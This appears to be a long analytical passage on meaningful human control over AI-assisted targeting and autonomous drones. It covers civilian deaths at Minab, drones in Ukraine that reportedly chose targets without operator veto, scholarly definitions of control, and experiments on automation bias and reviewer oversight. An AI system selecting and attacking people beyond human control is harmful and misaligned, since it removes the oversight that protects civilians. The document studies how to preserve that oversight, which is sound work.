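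In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reproduces his office's breakdown: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The research group Airwars, which records victims' names and ages from open sources, has documented more than 100 schoolchildren among the dead, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The US government has not confirmed a toll. The best-supported figure is therefore slightly above 150, although the prosecutor works for a government that was at war with the United States.

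A photo caption in the Fox News article puts the two reported strikes on the school about 40 minutes apart. A caption is weak evidence, but if the timing is right, someone might have had time to discover the mistake before the second missile arrived. A review that ended with the approval could not have used that time.

### Ukraine: after the link is lost

In Ukraine, the pressure to take people out of the loop comes more from jamming than from the number of targets. Both sides jam the radio signals that carry the pilot's commands and the drone's video, and the link often fails in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy.

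Engineers on both sides have responded with terminal guidance. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks the software onto it, and the software then tracks the target and steers the drone to it, even if the link drops. According to a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which summarizes the report, adds that one company sells a module for $50 to $100 and that the most widely used system can follow a vehicle at 80 kilometres an hour.

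With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target and sees it on live video. The officers who adopted Lavender's lists may have seen less. But the pilot can't change the decision once the link fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. If the link fails at the start of that kilometre and a civilian then runs up to the truck, nobody can call off the attack. With a working link, the pilot could have tried to turn the drone away. However, jamming can send a drone without terminal guidance into the wrong place, so the guidance may protect some bystanders while endangering others.

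The drone's software can also find targets before the pilot does. CSIS reported that target recognition in combat works at about one kilometre on average, up from 300 metres. After interviewing Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, it concluded that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield found, selected and attacked targets on its own.

Two reports published in the summer of 2026 challenge that conclusion. In June, New Scientist reported that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of Aero Center, had described a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a chosen area in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called Terminator mode, in which they were to attack everything their software recognized there. The operators had no video and no way to intervene, according to Главком's Ukrainian account, *Автономні дрони без пілота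 вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*.

Kokhanovskyy said that the drones had killed a couple of soldiers and destroyed one truck. The evidence for this is poor. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* points out that there is no recording of the attack and no other published proof. The team inferred the result from later flights over the area by piloted drones, but bodies and a wrecked truck near Bakhmut could have had many other causes. Kokhanovskyy also builds drones for a living and told the story at a press event arranged by a Ukrainian embassy, although it is hard to see what his government gained from a story about a practice it forbids.

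Even by his account, this was a single test. Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and a person has to identify and confirm the target. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator in control. Kokhanovskyy said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules.

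The other report concerns the Russian drone that struck the gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July. In this case investigators had wreckage, in which they found an onboard Nvidia computer and no communication antenna. Debris from other strikes in the region showed the same combination, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. This led Ukrainian air defence commanders to suspect that the drones were choosing targets by themselves, and investigators who examined the parts later agreed.

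This is stronger evidence than Kokhanovskyy's account because it doesn't depend on one person's word, and the same parts turned up more than once. Without an antenna, no pilot could have steered the drone at the end of its flight. The parts alone are weaker evidence of how the drone picked the propane tanks. Software trained to recognize such tanks could have selected them, but operators could also have marked the place before launch. A drone can reach a marked place without a radio link by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Ukrainian intelligence believes that another Russian model, the V2U, navigates this way. The investigators favoured selection by the software, but they described the tanks only as the most likely target, and most of the investigators were on one side of the war.

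In both cases a person chose an area and a machine apparently chose what to hit in it, and nobody could veto that choice once the drone was operating on its own. Whoever sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia may have had hours to think about the gas station but, according to the investigators, had no way of seeing who was standing next to the tanks when the drone arrived.

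## When is human control meaningful?

On most accounts, people have meaningful control over an attack only if someone understands it well enough to answer for it and could have prevented it. By that standard, an officer who checks only that a target's name belongs to a man has little control over the bombing he approves. The accounts differ on whether a person must approve each attack, and on whether the person in control must be the one at the screen.

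### The button and the light

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organization that campaigns against harmful weapons. A British minister had just told Parliament that weapons "will always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had argued in a doctrine note that a drone could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without a person's authorization, if its software properly assessed what the law requires. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control alone excludes almost nothing. It asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

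Article 36 listed three requirements:

- Information. The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting this target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
- Action. A human operator does something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats by the organization Article 36, describes a hypothetical person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop, since nothing fires until they press the button, but has no meaningful control.

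The memo also describes a weapon that people may control without choosing the exact target. A commander chooses a patch of ground, and a sensor-fused shell searches it and attacks the first object that gives off heat like an armoured vehicle. A tractor or a school bus might match too. If the patch is small and the search is short, the commander can reasonably know what else is there. The commander can know less as the area grows and the search gets longer.

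### Starting from existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, agreed that merely pressing a button is not meaningful control, but thought some campaigners wanted a kind of control that has rarely existed in war. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had demanded that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that a catapult's rock could not be stopped after launch. They consider a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range to be in control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide and may know the target only through sensors.

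One proposal for meaningful human control has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use. No single person needs all the information, because people can rely on colleagues who are responsible for their own part.

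Human control can be meaningful without a person approving every shot. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that fire under human supervision, and they regard these systems as meaningfully controlled. People decide when to switch the systems on and what rules they operate under, and can switch them off.

This approach keeps the standard realistic, but it risks approving arrangements because armies already use them. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of how a weapon's failure might leave nobody accountable, and the Patriot in automatic mode is one of these supervised defensive systems. Their third component offers a solution. The officer who believed that a launch still needed her decision did not understand the mode her system was in, so her unit lacked control that a better trained unit might have had. But this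 means we can't tell from the type of weapon alone whether people control it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wanted a definition that engineers could design for. They began with a philosophical theory of responsibility, which holds that to be responsible for an action, a person must decide on it in a way that responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe phobia can fail the first condition, because he may see an excellent reason to go outside and help someone and still be unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as a single decision-making mechanism and apply the same two conditions to it.

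Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to spare children. The system would have to detect any children at the target and hold fire, without reporting children who aren't there. A weapon that has hit only fighters so far can still fail this test, because it might have fired even with children present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a weapon to a classifier that told wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow. Its answers were right until someone showed it a husky in the snow. They accept that no system is perfectly reliable, so someone has to decide how much reliability is enough.

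The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who helps to design or use the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be at the controls when the weapon fires. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink beforehand. A commander can likewise be responsible for a decision made hours before an attack.

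The same person has to meet both halves of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this example has meaningful control, even though no misuse is intended. Something similar may have happened before the Minab strike, if the officials' account is right. Some personnel expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, while its maker says identifying such deficiencies is not its responsibility.

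Meaningful control in this sense makes an attack attributable to a person, but it does not make the attack right. A commander who knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, can have meaningful control over the resulting war crime, because the commander understands the weapon and it does what the commander wants.

### Three roles for the person

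Another account begins with three reasons for involving a person. As a fail-safe, the person catches machine errors that a human would not make, such as mistaking a school bus for something else. As the bearer of accountability, the person has the knowledge and intent that a court needs to convict someone of a war crime. As a moral agent, the person ensures that a decision to kill comes from someone who can grasp what killing means. This third role would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than people.

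On this account, how much control people need over a weapon depends on what it attacks, where it operates and how predictable it is. The default is strict, and states would have to agree on any exception.

| Division of work | Where the account allows it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Generally |
| Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Generally |
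| Software selects a target and a person approves it | By agreed exception, such as planned targets or places without civilians |
| Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects such as missiles |
| Software selects and attacks alone | Not allowed, unless limits on area and time are so tight that the decision is still traceable to a person |

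The history of the British Brimstone missile shows why the place matters. An early version searched an area for targets by itself. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified version that a person could guide to a target with a laser.

These levels describe who selects and who approves targets, but not how carefully they do so. According to the table, an officer who picks one of five suggestions has more control than an officer who approves a single one. But the first might spend ten seconds looking at all five, while the second might study the footage for an hour. The account therefore also requires operators to be trained and able to understand why the machine suggests a target, but this leaves open how much understanding is enough.

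### Fifteen seconds to decide

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, describes a hypothetical strike in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A campaign planner has authorized a Reaper drone equipped with AI to strike in remote areas. The drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle there, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests authorization to strike from its operators. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires without an answer. Six noncombatants die.

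Hesitation did not prevent the attack, so the operator was on the loop at best, much like the Patriot officer, even though the request for approval makes the operator appear to be in the loop.

A second version of the case is the same except that the operator approves the strike with three seconds left. The other writers discuss neither version, so the verdicts below are inferences from their conditions.

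| Account | The drone fires without an answer | The operator approves in time |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No control, because no operator started the attack | Control only if the crew and planners had adequate information |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Control only if the planner's permission was informed enough, which is doubtful | Control if the operator was trained and knew enough to judge the strike lawful |
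| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Control only if the drone would respond to the presence of civilians and someone understood its limits | The same test for the drone and crew together |
| Three roles | No control, because a veto is not enough for an attack on people | No control, unless states had agreed to an exception |

The accounts disagree most about the second version. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a pilot can decide in seconds, so fifteen seconds would not disqualify the operator. The judgment depends on what the operator knew beforehand. If an analyst had followed the vehicle all morning and identified everyone in it, the operator might need the fifteen seconds only to check that nothing had changed. If the vehicle first appeared with the alert, the operator would have to do all of that work in fifteen seconds.

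Under the three-role account, even the well-informed operator lacks meaningful control. Software selected a moving vehicle with people in it, close to homes, and prompted the operator to approve or reject the strike. That combination fits none of the suggested exceptions. The rule is cautious, but it could forbid a strike that a careful crew had good reason to approve.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test gives less weight to the button press. It depends on whether civilians in or near the vehicle would have changed the outcome. If the operator saw only a box and a label, and would have approved the strike regardless of who was there, the approval did not make the system respond to the reason that mattered. In the original version, the operator's doubt was also a reason to wait, and the drone did not respond to it.

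### Is the operator the right person to look at?

Trabucco thinks asking only about the operator is a mistake, because developers set the limits of the drone's behaviour and the planner decided to use it there and let it strike. She also criticises each of Article 36's requirements: the law of war already demands adequate information, approving every attack would give up the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and accountability comes after the attack, too late to affect what the weapon does.

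Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have an answer to her last point. They want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, not just to identify a culprit. A planner who expects to be held responsible for six deaths may write stricter instructions. Her point about speed is a reason to want less human control in some cases, but it does not show that a faster weapon is under meaningful control.

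Even a conventional air strike can look like pressing a button when a light comes on. In *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC blog post that does not express the organization's position, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who attacks a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy, rainy night. Before take-off, the pilot receives the coordinates, a description of the target, an estimate of civilian harm and recommended weapons. The pilot flies within range without seeing the compound. The computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses the switch, and the bombs steer themselves. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

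Ekelhof concludes that we should ask how the whole military organization controls critical targeting decisions. Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders examined the compound before the pilot took off. She calls this distributed control. She also warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of how armed forces choose targets could weaken existing law.

Ekelhof is right that the pilot's ignorance does not make this attack uncontrolled. But her example works because the target was a fixed compound that others could examine in advance. Nobody could have examined the vehicle in Trabucco's story in advance if the drone had only just found it. The planner had approved a kind of strike in a kind of place, so the remaining control over that particular strike depended on the operator. Operators need to know more about a target when the organization knows less about it in advance. Yet Ekelhof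 notes that pilots may receive very little information about such sudden targets, sometimes not even what type of target it is.

Dividing control among several people can also hide a failure, because each may assume that someone else has checked. This may have happened in Uruzgan, where the ground commander relied on reports from a drone crew that left out much of the crew's doubt. Horowitz and Scharre accept that people may rely on others, but say this must not become "blind trust".

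### When the screen shapes the judgment

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz raises a more basic doubt, which would remain even if the operator had more time. Schwarz rejects the idea that a weapon is a neutral tool directed by its user. The software shapes the judgment that is supposed to control it, because it selects what the operator sees and offers a short list of possible actions.

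She describes three limits on the operator. The first is cognitive, and includes automation bias and a tendency to treat the machine as the expert. The second is knowledge, because a machine-learning system represents the world through patterns in past data, and its users often can't tell which patterns led to a recommendation. The third is time, because a fast system creates a sense of urgency that favours action over reflection. She also fears that people who work this way for long enough may lose some of their skill in making moral decisions.

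Trabucco gives an example of how a display can influence an operator. One display shows a 95 percent probability that a target is an enemy, while another stresses the 5 percent probability that it is not. The information is the same, but operators may react differently. If the wording can change whether the target is killed, it is hard to say that the operator's own judgment decided it.

However, people also influence one another. The Uruzgan crew's reports shaped the ground commander's judgment without any AI. If all such influence ruled out meaningful control, hardly any commander would ever have had it. Schwarz partly answers this objection by arguing that an operator usually knows something about a commander's training, preferences and biases, and can use this to decide whether to challenge an order. An opaque program gives the operator much less information for that decision.

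The evidence on deference is also too mixed to support a general conclusion. Many of Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot that was guessing, but West Point cadets who could check the advice seldom accepted a wrong answer. This suggests that Schwarz's argument applies best to software whose recommendations nobody can check, and that better displays and more time could weaken it elsewhere. Schwarz is "doubtful" about control but does not call it impossible, and she still considers the phrase useful in law for preserving a minimum of human involvement.

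### Who takes the blame

Requiring a human to be present may do harm if that person has too little control, because it provides someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, according to a summary of Elish's work on EPIC, a website about ethnography. One example is the control-room staff at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979.

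If a Reaper operator had fifteen seconds to decide on a strike and approved it with three seconds left, the operator would be an obvious candidate for blame. The log would show the operator's name and the time of approval, but it might not show who chose the fifteen-second window, tested the classifier or allowed the drone to operate near homes. Trabucco expects the public to focus on the operator even when the drone fires by itself.

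Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes found that Aegis had worked as designed, although the design made it easy to attribute another aircraft's code to the airliner. The crew also made errors that the display did not force on them, but investigators can overlook a bad design if they stop at finding that a system worked as designed.

This is a particular danger for the account with three roles, since one role is to attract accountability. Its defenders can reply that a just conviction requires knowledge and intent, which an uninformed operator lacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly warn that blaming people who did not have the relevant control is unfair and hard to enforce in court. But operators can also be blamed outside court, and can lose their careers or live with moral injury without any trial. It is therefore unfair to give them responsibility without the means to exercise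 control, such as time, information and the authority to refuse.

Holding nobody responsible for the deaths is also a mistake, and it happens when everyone near the weapon can blame the software and the software's makers can blame the users. Elish's argument supports assigning responsibility more accurately. It does not excuse an operator who had an hour to review clear footage but did not look at it.

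### Is the phrase too vague for law?

People who favour meaningful human control may mean different things by it. In 2014, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) pointed out that many speakers had dropped Article 36's reference to individual attacks. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* lists three things that might be controlled: weapon systems, their critical functions, or individual attacks. A commander who can switch off a weapon has some control over the system but may have none over its next attack.

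Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, the phrase "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to solve the problem. The British government later accepted part of this criticism. It called working definitions of autonomous weapons and of human control "an essential first step" for the 2017 international talks, according to Article 36's *UK government*.

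A vague rule can still be useful. The rule on proportionality is vague too, and Article 36 argues that such rules depend on people making moral judgments. But states agree that the proportionality rule binds them, while they do not agree that the law requires meaningful human control. Trabucco notes that the law of war contains no explicit requirement for human control and requires only that people comply with their existing obligations when they use weapons.

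Horowitz and Scharre describe two views of what the phrase "meaningful human control" would add. On the first, it is a guide to designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. Some vagueness is then tolerable, because the existing rules still determine whether an attack was lawful. On the second, it is a new legal requirement, which would forbid a weapon without meaningful human control even if the weapon met every existing rule. A soldier or manufacturer could then break the law just by failing to meet the new standard, so they would need to know in advance what it requires.

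Rules for particular weapons and places would be more precise than a general requirement for "meaningful human control". A treaty could, for instance, allow a supervised gun to shoot down missiles at sea but forbid the same arrangement for attacks on vehicles in towns. States would have to negotiate each exception, and would probably have to revise the rules as weapons changed. If they adopted only the general requirement, one government could forbid the fifteen-second strike and another could permit it, and both could claim to comply.

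## What does an operator need in order to exercise control?

Governments that disagree about what "meaningful human control" means could still check whether an operator has what control requires. The operator needs evidence independent of the machine's label, time to weigh it, a workload that leaves room for judgment, knowledge of when the system fails, authority to refuse without penalty, and feedback on what the weapon hit. Experiments suggest that it helps to judge a case before seeing the machine's advice and to experience the machine's mistakes in training. Explanations and second reviewers, two other common remedies, help less than one might expect.

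A NATO research group spent four years on a similar list. Boardman and McNeish describe its six dimensions of control in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. A person should be free to choose among the possible actions, be able to change what the system does, have time to do so, understand the situation, understand the system, and be able to predict its behaviour. The group turned these into model requirements for engineers, one of which is that a system shall give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand what is happening, predict what the system will do, decide and act.

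The group put phrases such as "sufficient time" in brackets, for each project to replace with something measurable. This was reasonable, since a missile defence gun and a list of buildings need different numbers. But most of the difficulty is in choosing those numbers, and a contractor can't fail a test until they are set. The table lists what an inspector could look for.

| Condition | What an inspector could check | What might supply it |
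|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Whether reviewers can open the footage or raw intelligence, and how often they do | A judgment recorded before the label appears; a second reviewer who can't see the first answer |
| Time | Minutes spent on each target, from the log | A minimum review period; limits set before the mission |
| Manageable workload | Targets per reviewer per hour, and the reviewer's other duties | A cap on how fast the software sends targets |
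| Knowledge of failures | Whether reviewers can say where the system tends to be wrong | Stated reliability; training on its mistakes |
| Authority to refuse | How often reviewers refuse, and what happens to them afterwards | Written protection; a way to report concerns |
| Feedback | The share of decisions whose outcome reviewers learn | Debriefs after strikes and after refusals |

### Evidence the machine did not supply

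A reviewer who sees only a box and a label can do little except agree with them. Access to other evidence isn't enough if reviewers can skip it, as the officers who used Lavender could with the raw intelligence. Designers can make reviewers think before they see the machine's answer, a technique researchers call cognitive forcing.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they simply saw the advice and an explanation. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an army that chose its software by user preference might reject the safer version.

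Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot even after making their own judgments first, but they could not look at the picture again. Judging first should work better when the reviewer can reopen the footage and check for what the machine reported.

A second reviewer is a common safeguard, but adding one did not help in the best-known experiment on it. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared people working alone on a simulated flight task with two-person crews whose members both watched the same automation. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated directions and to miss events that the automation failed to report.

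How much a second review adds can therefore depend on whether the second reviewer knows the first reviewer's decision. Suppose software sends 100 wrong targets to a reviewer who catches 60 percent of them. If a second, equally accurate reviewer examines the remaining 40 from scratch, and the two reviewers' errors are independent, the pair catches 84. If the second reviewer knows that a colleague approved the targets, and so properly examines only one in four, the pair catches 66. An inspector can detect this drop in attention by comparing how long second reviewers spend on targets when they do and don't know the first decision.

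Ioana Puscas's 2022 UNIDIR report, *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats the interface as central to human control because operators use it to learn about the system and intervene in it. She does not regard good design as a substitute for training. An interface that puts the raw footage one click away lets operators make independent checks, but whether they do depends on their training, their orders and how many targets are waiting.

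### Enough time for how many targets?

Engineers can break the NATO group's time requirement into steps and time each one in a simulator. If a trained operator takes 20 seconds to work out what a drone has detected, 30 to check the surrounding street and 5 to respond, the operator needs 55 seconds in total, and a system that allows only 15 fails the requirement.

The same measurement sets a maximum rate for reviewing a list of targets. If a proper check takes 12 minutes and two people must check each target, four reviewers can handle ten targets an hour. If the software produces 30 an hour, the commander has to let a queue build up, find eight more reviewers or accept worse checks. A cap in the software would at least make the commander choose openly, whereas without one the reviewers will probably make the choice themselves by hurrying.

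An operator who must approve everything will have less attention for the approvals that matter. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town, where they worked with unarmed robot dogs after an explosion. Several soldiers said that control mattered to them, but not if approving many robot actions added to their workload. In response, the researchers added a limit on communication to their requirements. Eight people's remarks are weak evidence about soldiers in general, but they fit what is known about workload.

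### Knowing when the system fails

Telling people how reliable a machine is can help, as it did with the Canadian rifle aid, but only if the figure applies to the decision they are making. A figure measured at the front line would mislead people reviewing targets in a town with few fighters.

Experiments have found that explanations can increase misplaced trust in an AI, although van Diggelen's group recommends them as a way to prevent both blind trust and blanket distrust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. A targeting system that highlights what it classifies as a launch tube on a truck may persuade the officer in the same way,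 even if the object is a drainpipe.

People may also ignore explanations when they are busy. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), health professionals worked with a software agent to divide scarce care among simulated patients. The professionals hardly used the agent's explanations during the task, though they called them useful afterwards. An explanation probably helps most when it points to something the reviewer can check quickly, such as the date of the satellite image used to classify a target.

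Somewhat better evidence supports giving operators experience of the machine's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen it make mistakes in training later checked more of the evidence behind its diagnoses, though still not all of it. In the flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following the machine's wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the machine did not report).

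That is a serious gap for targeting, since some of the people who handled the Minab file apparently expected the software to warn them if the file was out of date. Training would need to include cases in which nothing on the screen looks wrong, and to cover more than trust in the software. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) separates automation bias from two other ways a person in control can lack awareness: not understanding the weapon, and not knowing enough about the place where it operates. An operator trained to question the software may still not know that a school has opened next to the target.

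### Refusing, and finding out afterwards

Researchers have tested the authority to refuse much less than the other conditions. Laboratory participants risk nothing by refusing, while an officer may fear losing a promotion or endangering the troops who asked for the strike. But *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. So it matters what superiors ask reviewers to justify. A unit that praises high numbers of approved targets and requires a written explanation only for refusals trains its reviewers to approve.

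Inspectors could check what happened to reviewers who refused targets. A refusal rate of zero over thousands of targets would be suspicious unless the software was extraordinarily good, though a high rate wouldn't prove careful judgment. The NATO group also wants a way for personnel to report misuse, ethical concerns and loss of control. A reviewer who fears an immediate superior would need to be able to report to someone else.

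Feedback affects how responsible people feel as well as what they learn. The health professionals in the triage study felt in control when the consequences of the team's choices appeared quickly, but felt less control and less responsibility when they came much later. An officer who approves targets all day and never hears what the missiles hit is in a similar position.

Reviewers may learn something from footage or ground reports about the targets they approved for a strike, but they seldom learn whether a man they spared was a fighter. If analysts also count every dead man as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, the targeting software will look more accurate than it is, and reviewers will learn to trust it too much. A useful debrief would follow up a sample of cases where reviewers refused a strike, and would let people outside the strike team judge who the dead were.

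### Limits set before the weapon leaves

People can exercise some control before a mission by restricting where the weapon operates, for how long and against what. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control, which people exercise at the moment the moral problem arises. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for adjustments. Prior control gives people more time to think but less information, because the situation may change before the weapon acts.

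Limits on time and area reduce that disadvantage. Suppose civilians drive into a search area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one vehicle arrives is about 18 percent during a two-hour search and 2.5 percent during a 15-minute one. If traffic is equally heavy everywhere, doubling the area doubles the average arrival rate. A commander can use these estimates if someone has measured the traffic.

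Van Diggelen and colleagues explain in the later paper on control patterns that the Harpy's two-hour maximum limits how far ahead the person launching it has to foresee events. Dutch engineers applied a similar idea to the Goalkeeper gun, which ships use against incoming missiles. Crews use its automatic mode only in open water and against fast missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

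Limits set in advance fail when something happens that nobody anticipated. The same paper gives the example of a drone that photographs a village on a route that avoids sacred buildings. If the drone meets a funeral procession on the way, its instructions don't cover the case, and the person who wrote them may have lost control. There is good evidence that preset limits can make a weapon's behaviour easier to predict in simple surroundings, but much less evidence that planners can predict what will happen in a crowded town.

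### Which decisions to leave to people

Van Diggelen's group at TNO, the Dutch applied research organization, starts from the rule that people make all moral decisions, meaning decisions that affect human values such as life, safety or privacy. Machines may carry out moral decisions only after people have made them. The people must also have enough time and information to decide, since otherwise they would take the blame without having control.

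The group uses team design patterns to describe how a team can divide the work. A pattern is a reusable diagram that shows who performs each task, which tasks are morally sensitive and when one member hands over to another. The 2023 chapter applies several of them to a surveillance drone that may invade the privacy of people below:

- The drone flies by itself while a person watches. When the person notices civilians, the person takes over and decides whether to fly higher.
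- A person decides before the flight that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule.
- Several people set such rules before the flight, each with their own knowledge.
- A person sets rules beforehand, and a person also decides at the moment when the sensitive action would take place.
- The drone's software recognizes that a situation is morally sensitive and hands the decision to a person.

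Setting rules beforehand and deciding again just before firing looks safest for the rocket launcher in the orchard. A commander could limit the attack to the orchard and forbid it within a set distance of the village, and the crew would still check for a family by the truck. Having a person watch for trouble is a weaker safeguard because people are bad at staying vigilant. Having the software alert a person when it needs help is less tiring, but the person may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

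The rule that machines make no moral decisions is also unclear for some weapons. The group thinks a guided torpedo only carries out a decision that people made at launch. It is less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognizes the sound of a certain type of ship, or an unmanned vessel with orders to attack whatever it classifies as a threat. The group leaves it to experts to judge where along this range a machine begins to interpret its instructions.

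Each arrangement also requires a different kind of understanding from the people involved. The later paper distinguishes five.

| Arrangement | Example | What people have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| One person controls the machine in real time | Small reconnaissance drone | What is happening now |
| Several people control it in real time | Reaper | What is happening now, pooled among the crew |
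| People give detailed instructions beforehand | Harpy | What could happen before the weapon acts |
| People give the machine a goal beforehand | Fictional drones that hunt a person by face | What could happen, and how the software would pursue the goal |
| People and machines coordinate as teammates | Soldiers and robots searching a house | When they are justified in trusting the machine |

The researchers doubt that anyone could control the drones that hunt by face, because the user would need to know how the software treats lookalikes, half-hidden faces and bystanders in every likely situation. In 2025 they judged that the last arrangement in the table was not yet feasible, because machines showed only basic forms of teamwork. AI has improved quickly since, but an army would still have to show that its soldiers' trust was justified. The researchers advise using the simplest arrangement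 the task allows, and moving down the table only for reasons such as jamming, the need for silence, speed or large numbers of machines.

### Measuring control with planted errors

TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* says the organization has a laboratory test for the degree of human control. The 2023 chapter proposes three measures. Researchers ask people how much control they felt, assess whether they had the skill, time and awareness to make the right decisions, and ask them afterwards whether the team's decisions matched their moral values.

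Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried a related method in a simulated pandemic. The method divides control into subjective, normative and moral components. Participants acted as physicians with too few resources for a rush of patients, and worked with three designs of human-AI team. Verhagen (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, had 72 people fight simulated fires with software that could make decisions itself or pass them to the person. Control, moral trust and agreement with the software were higher when the software was less autonomous.

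These experiments make control measurable, but a person can feel in control and be wrong. The crew watching the convoy in Uruzgan might have scored well on a questionnaire about control. Asking people later whether they approve of a decision works only if they have found out what happened. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) interviewed twelve experts and found both agreement and variation in their ideas of control.

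A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. The student thesis *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* comes close to this. Its participants did pandemic triage with either a biased or an unbiased software agent that gave no explanations, and those with the biased agent did not correct for the bias. Triage on a screen is very different from targeting, but the method would transfer well.

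An army could run the test on a replica of its own targeting system. It would take past recommendations for which investigators have since established the facts, and alter some of them. One altered file might describe a clinic as a barracks, another might label a water truck as a launcher, and a third might use pictures taken before a school opened. Reviewers would work through the files at different speeds, with and without other duties.

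| Recommendations per reviewer per hour | Planted errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26 of 30 | 5% |
| 20 | 18 of 30 | 4% |
| 60 | 6 of 30 | 2% |

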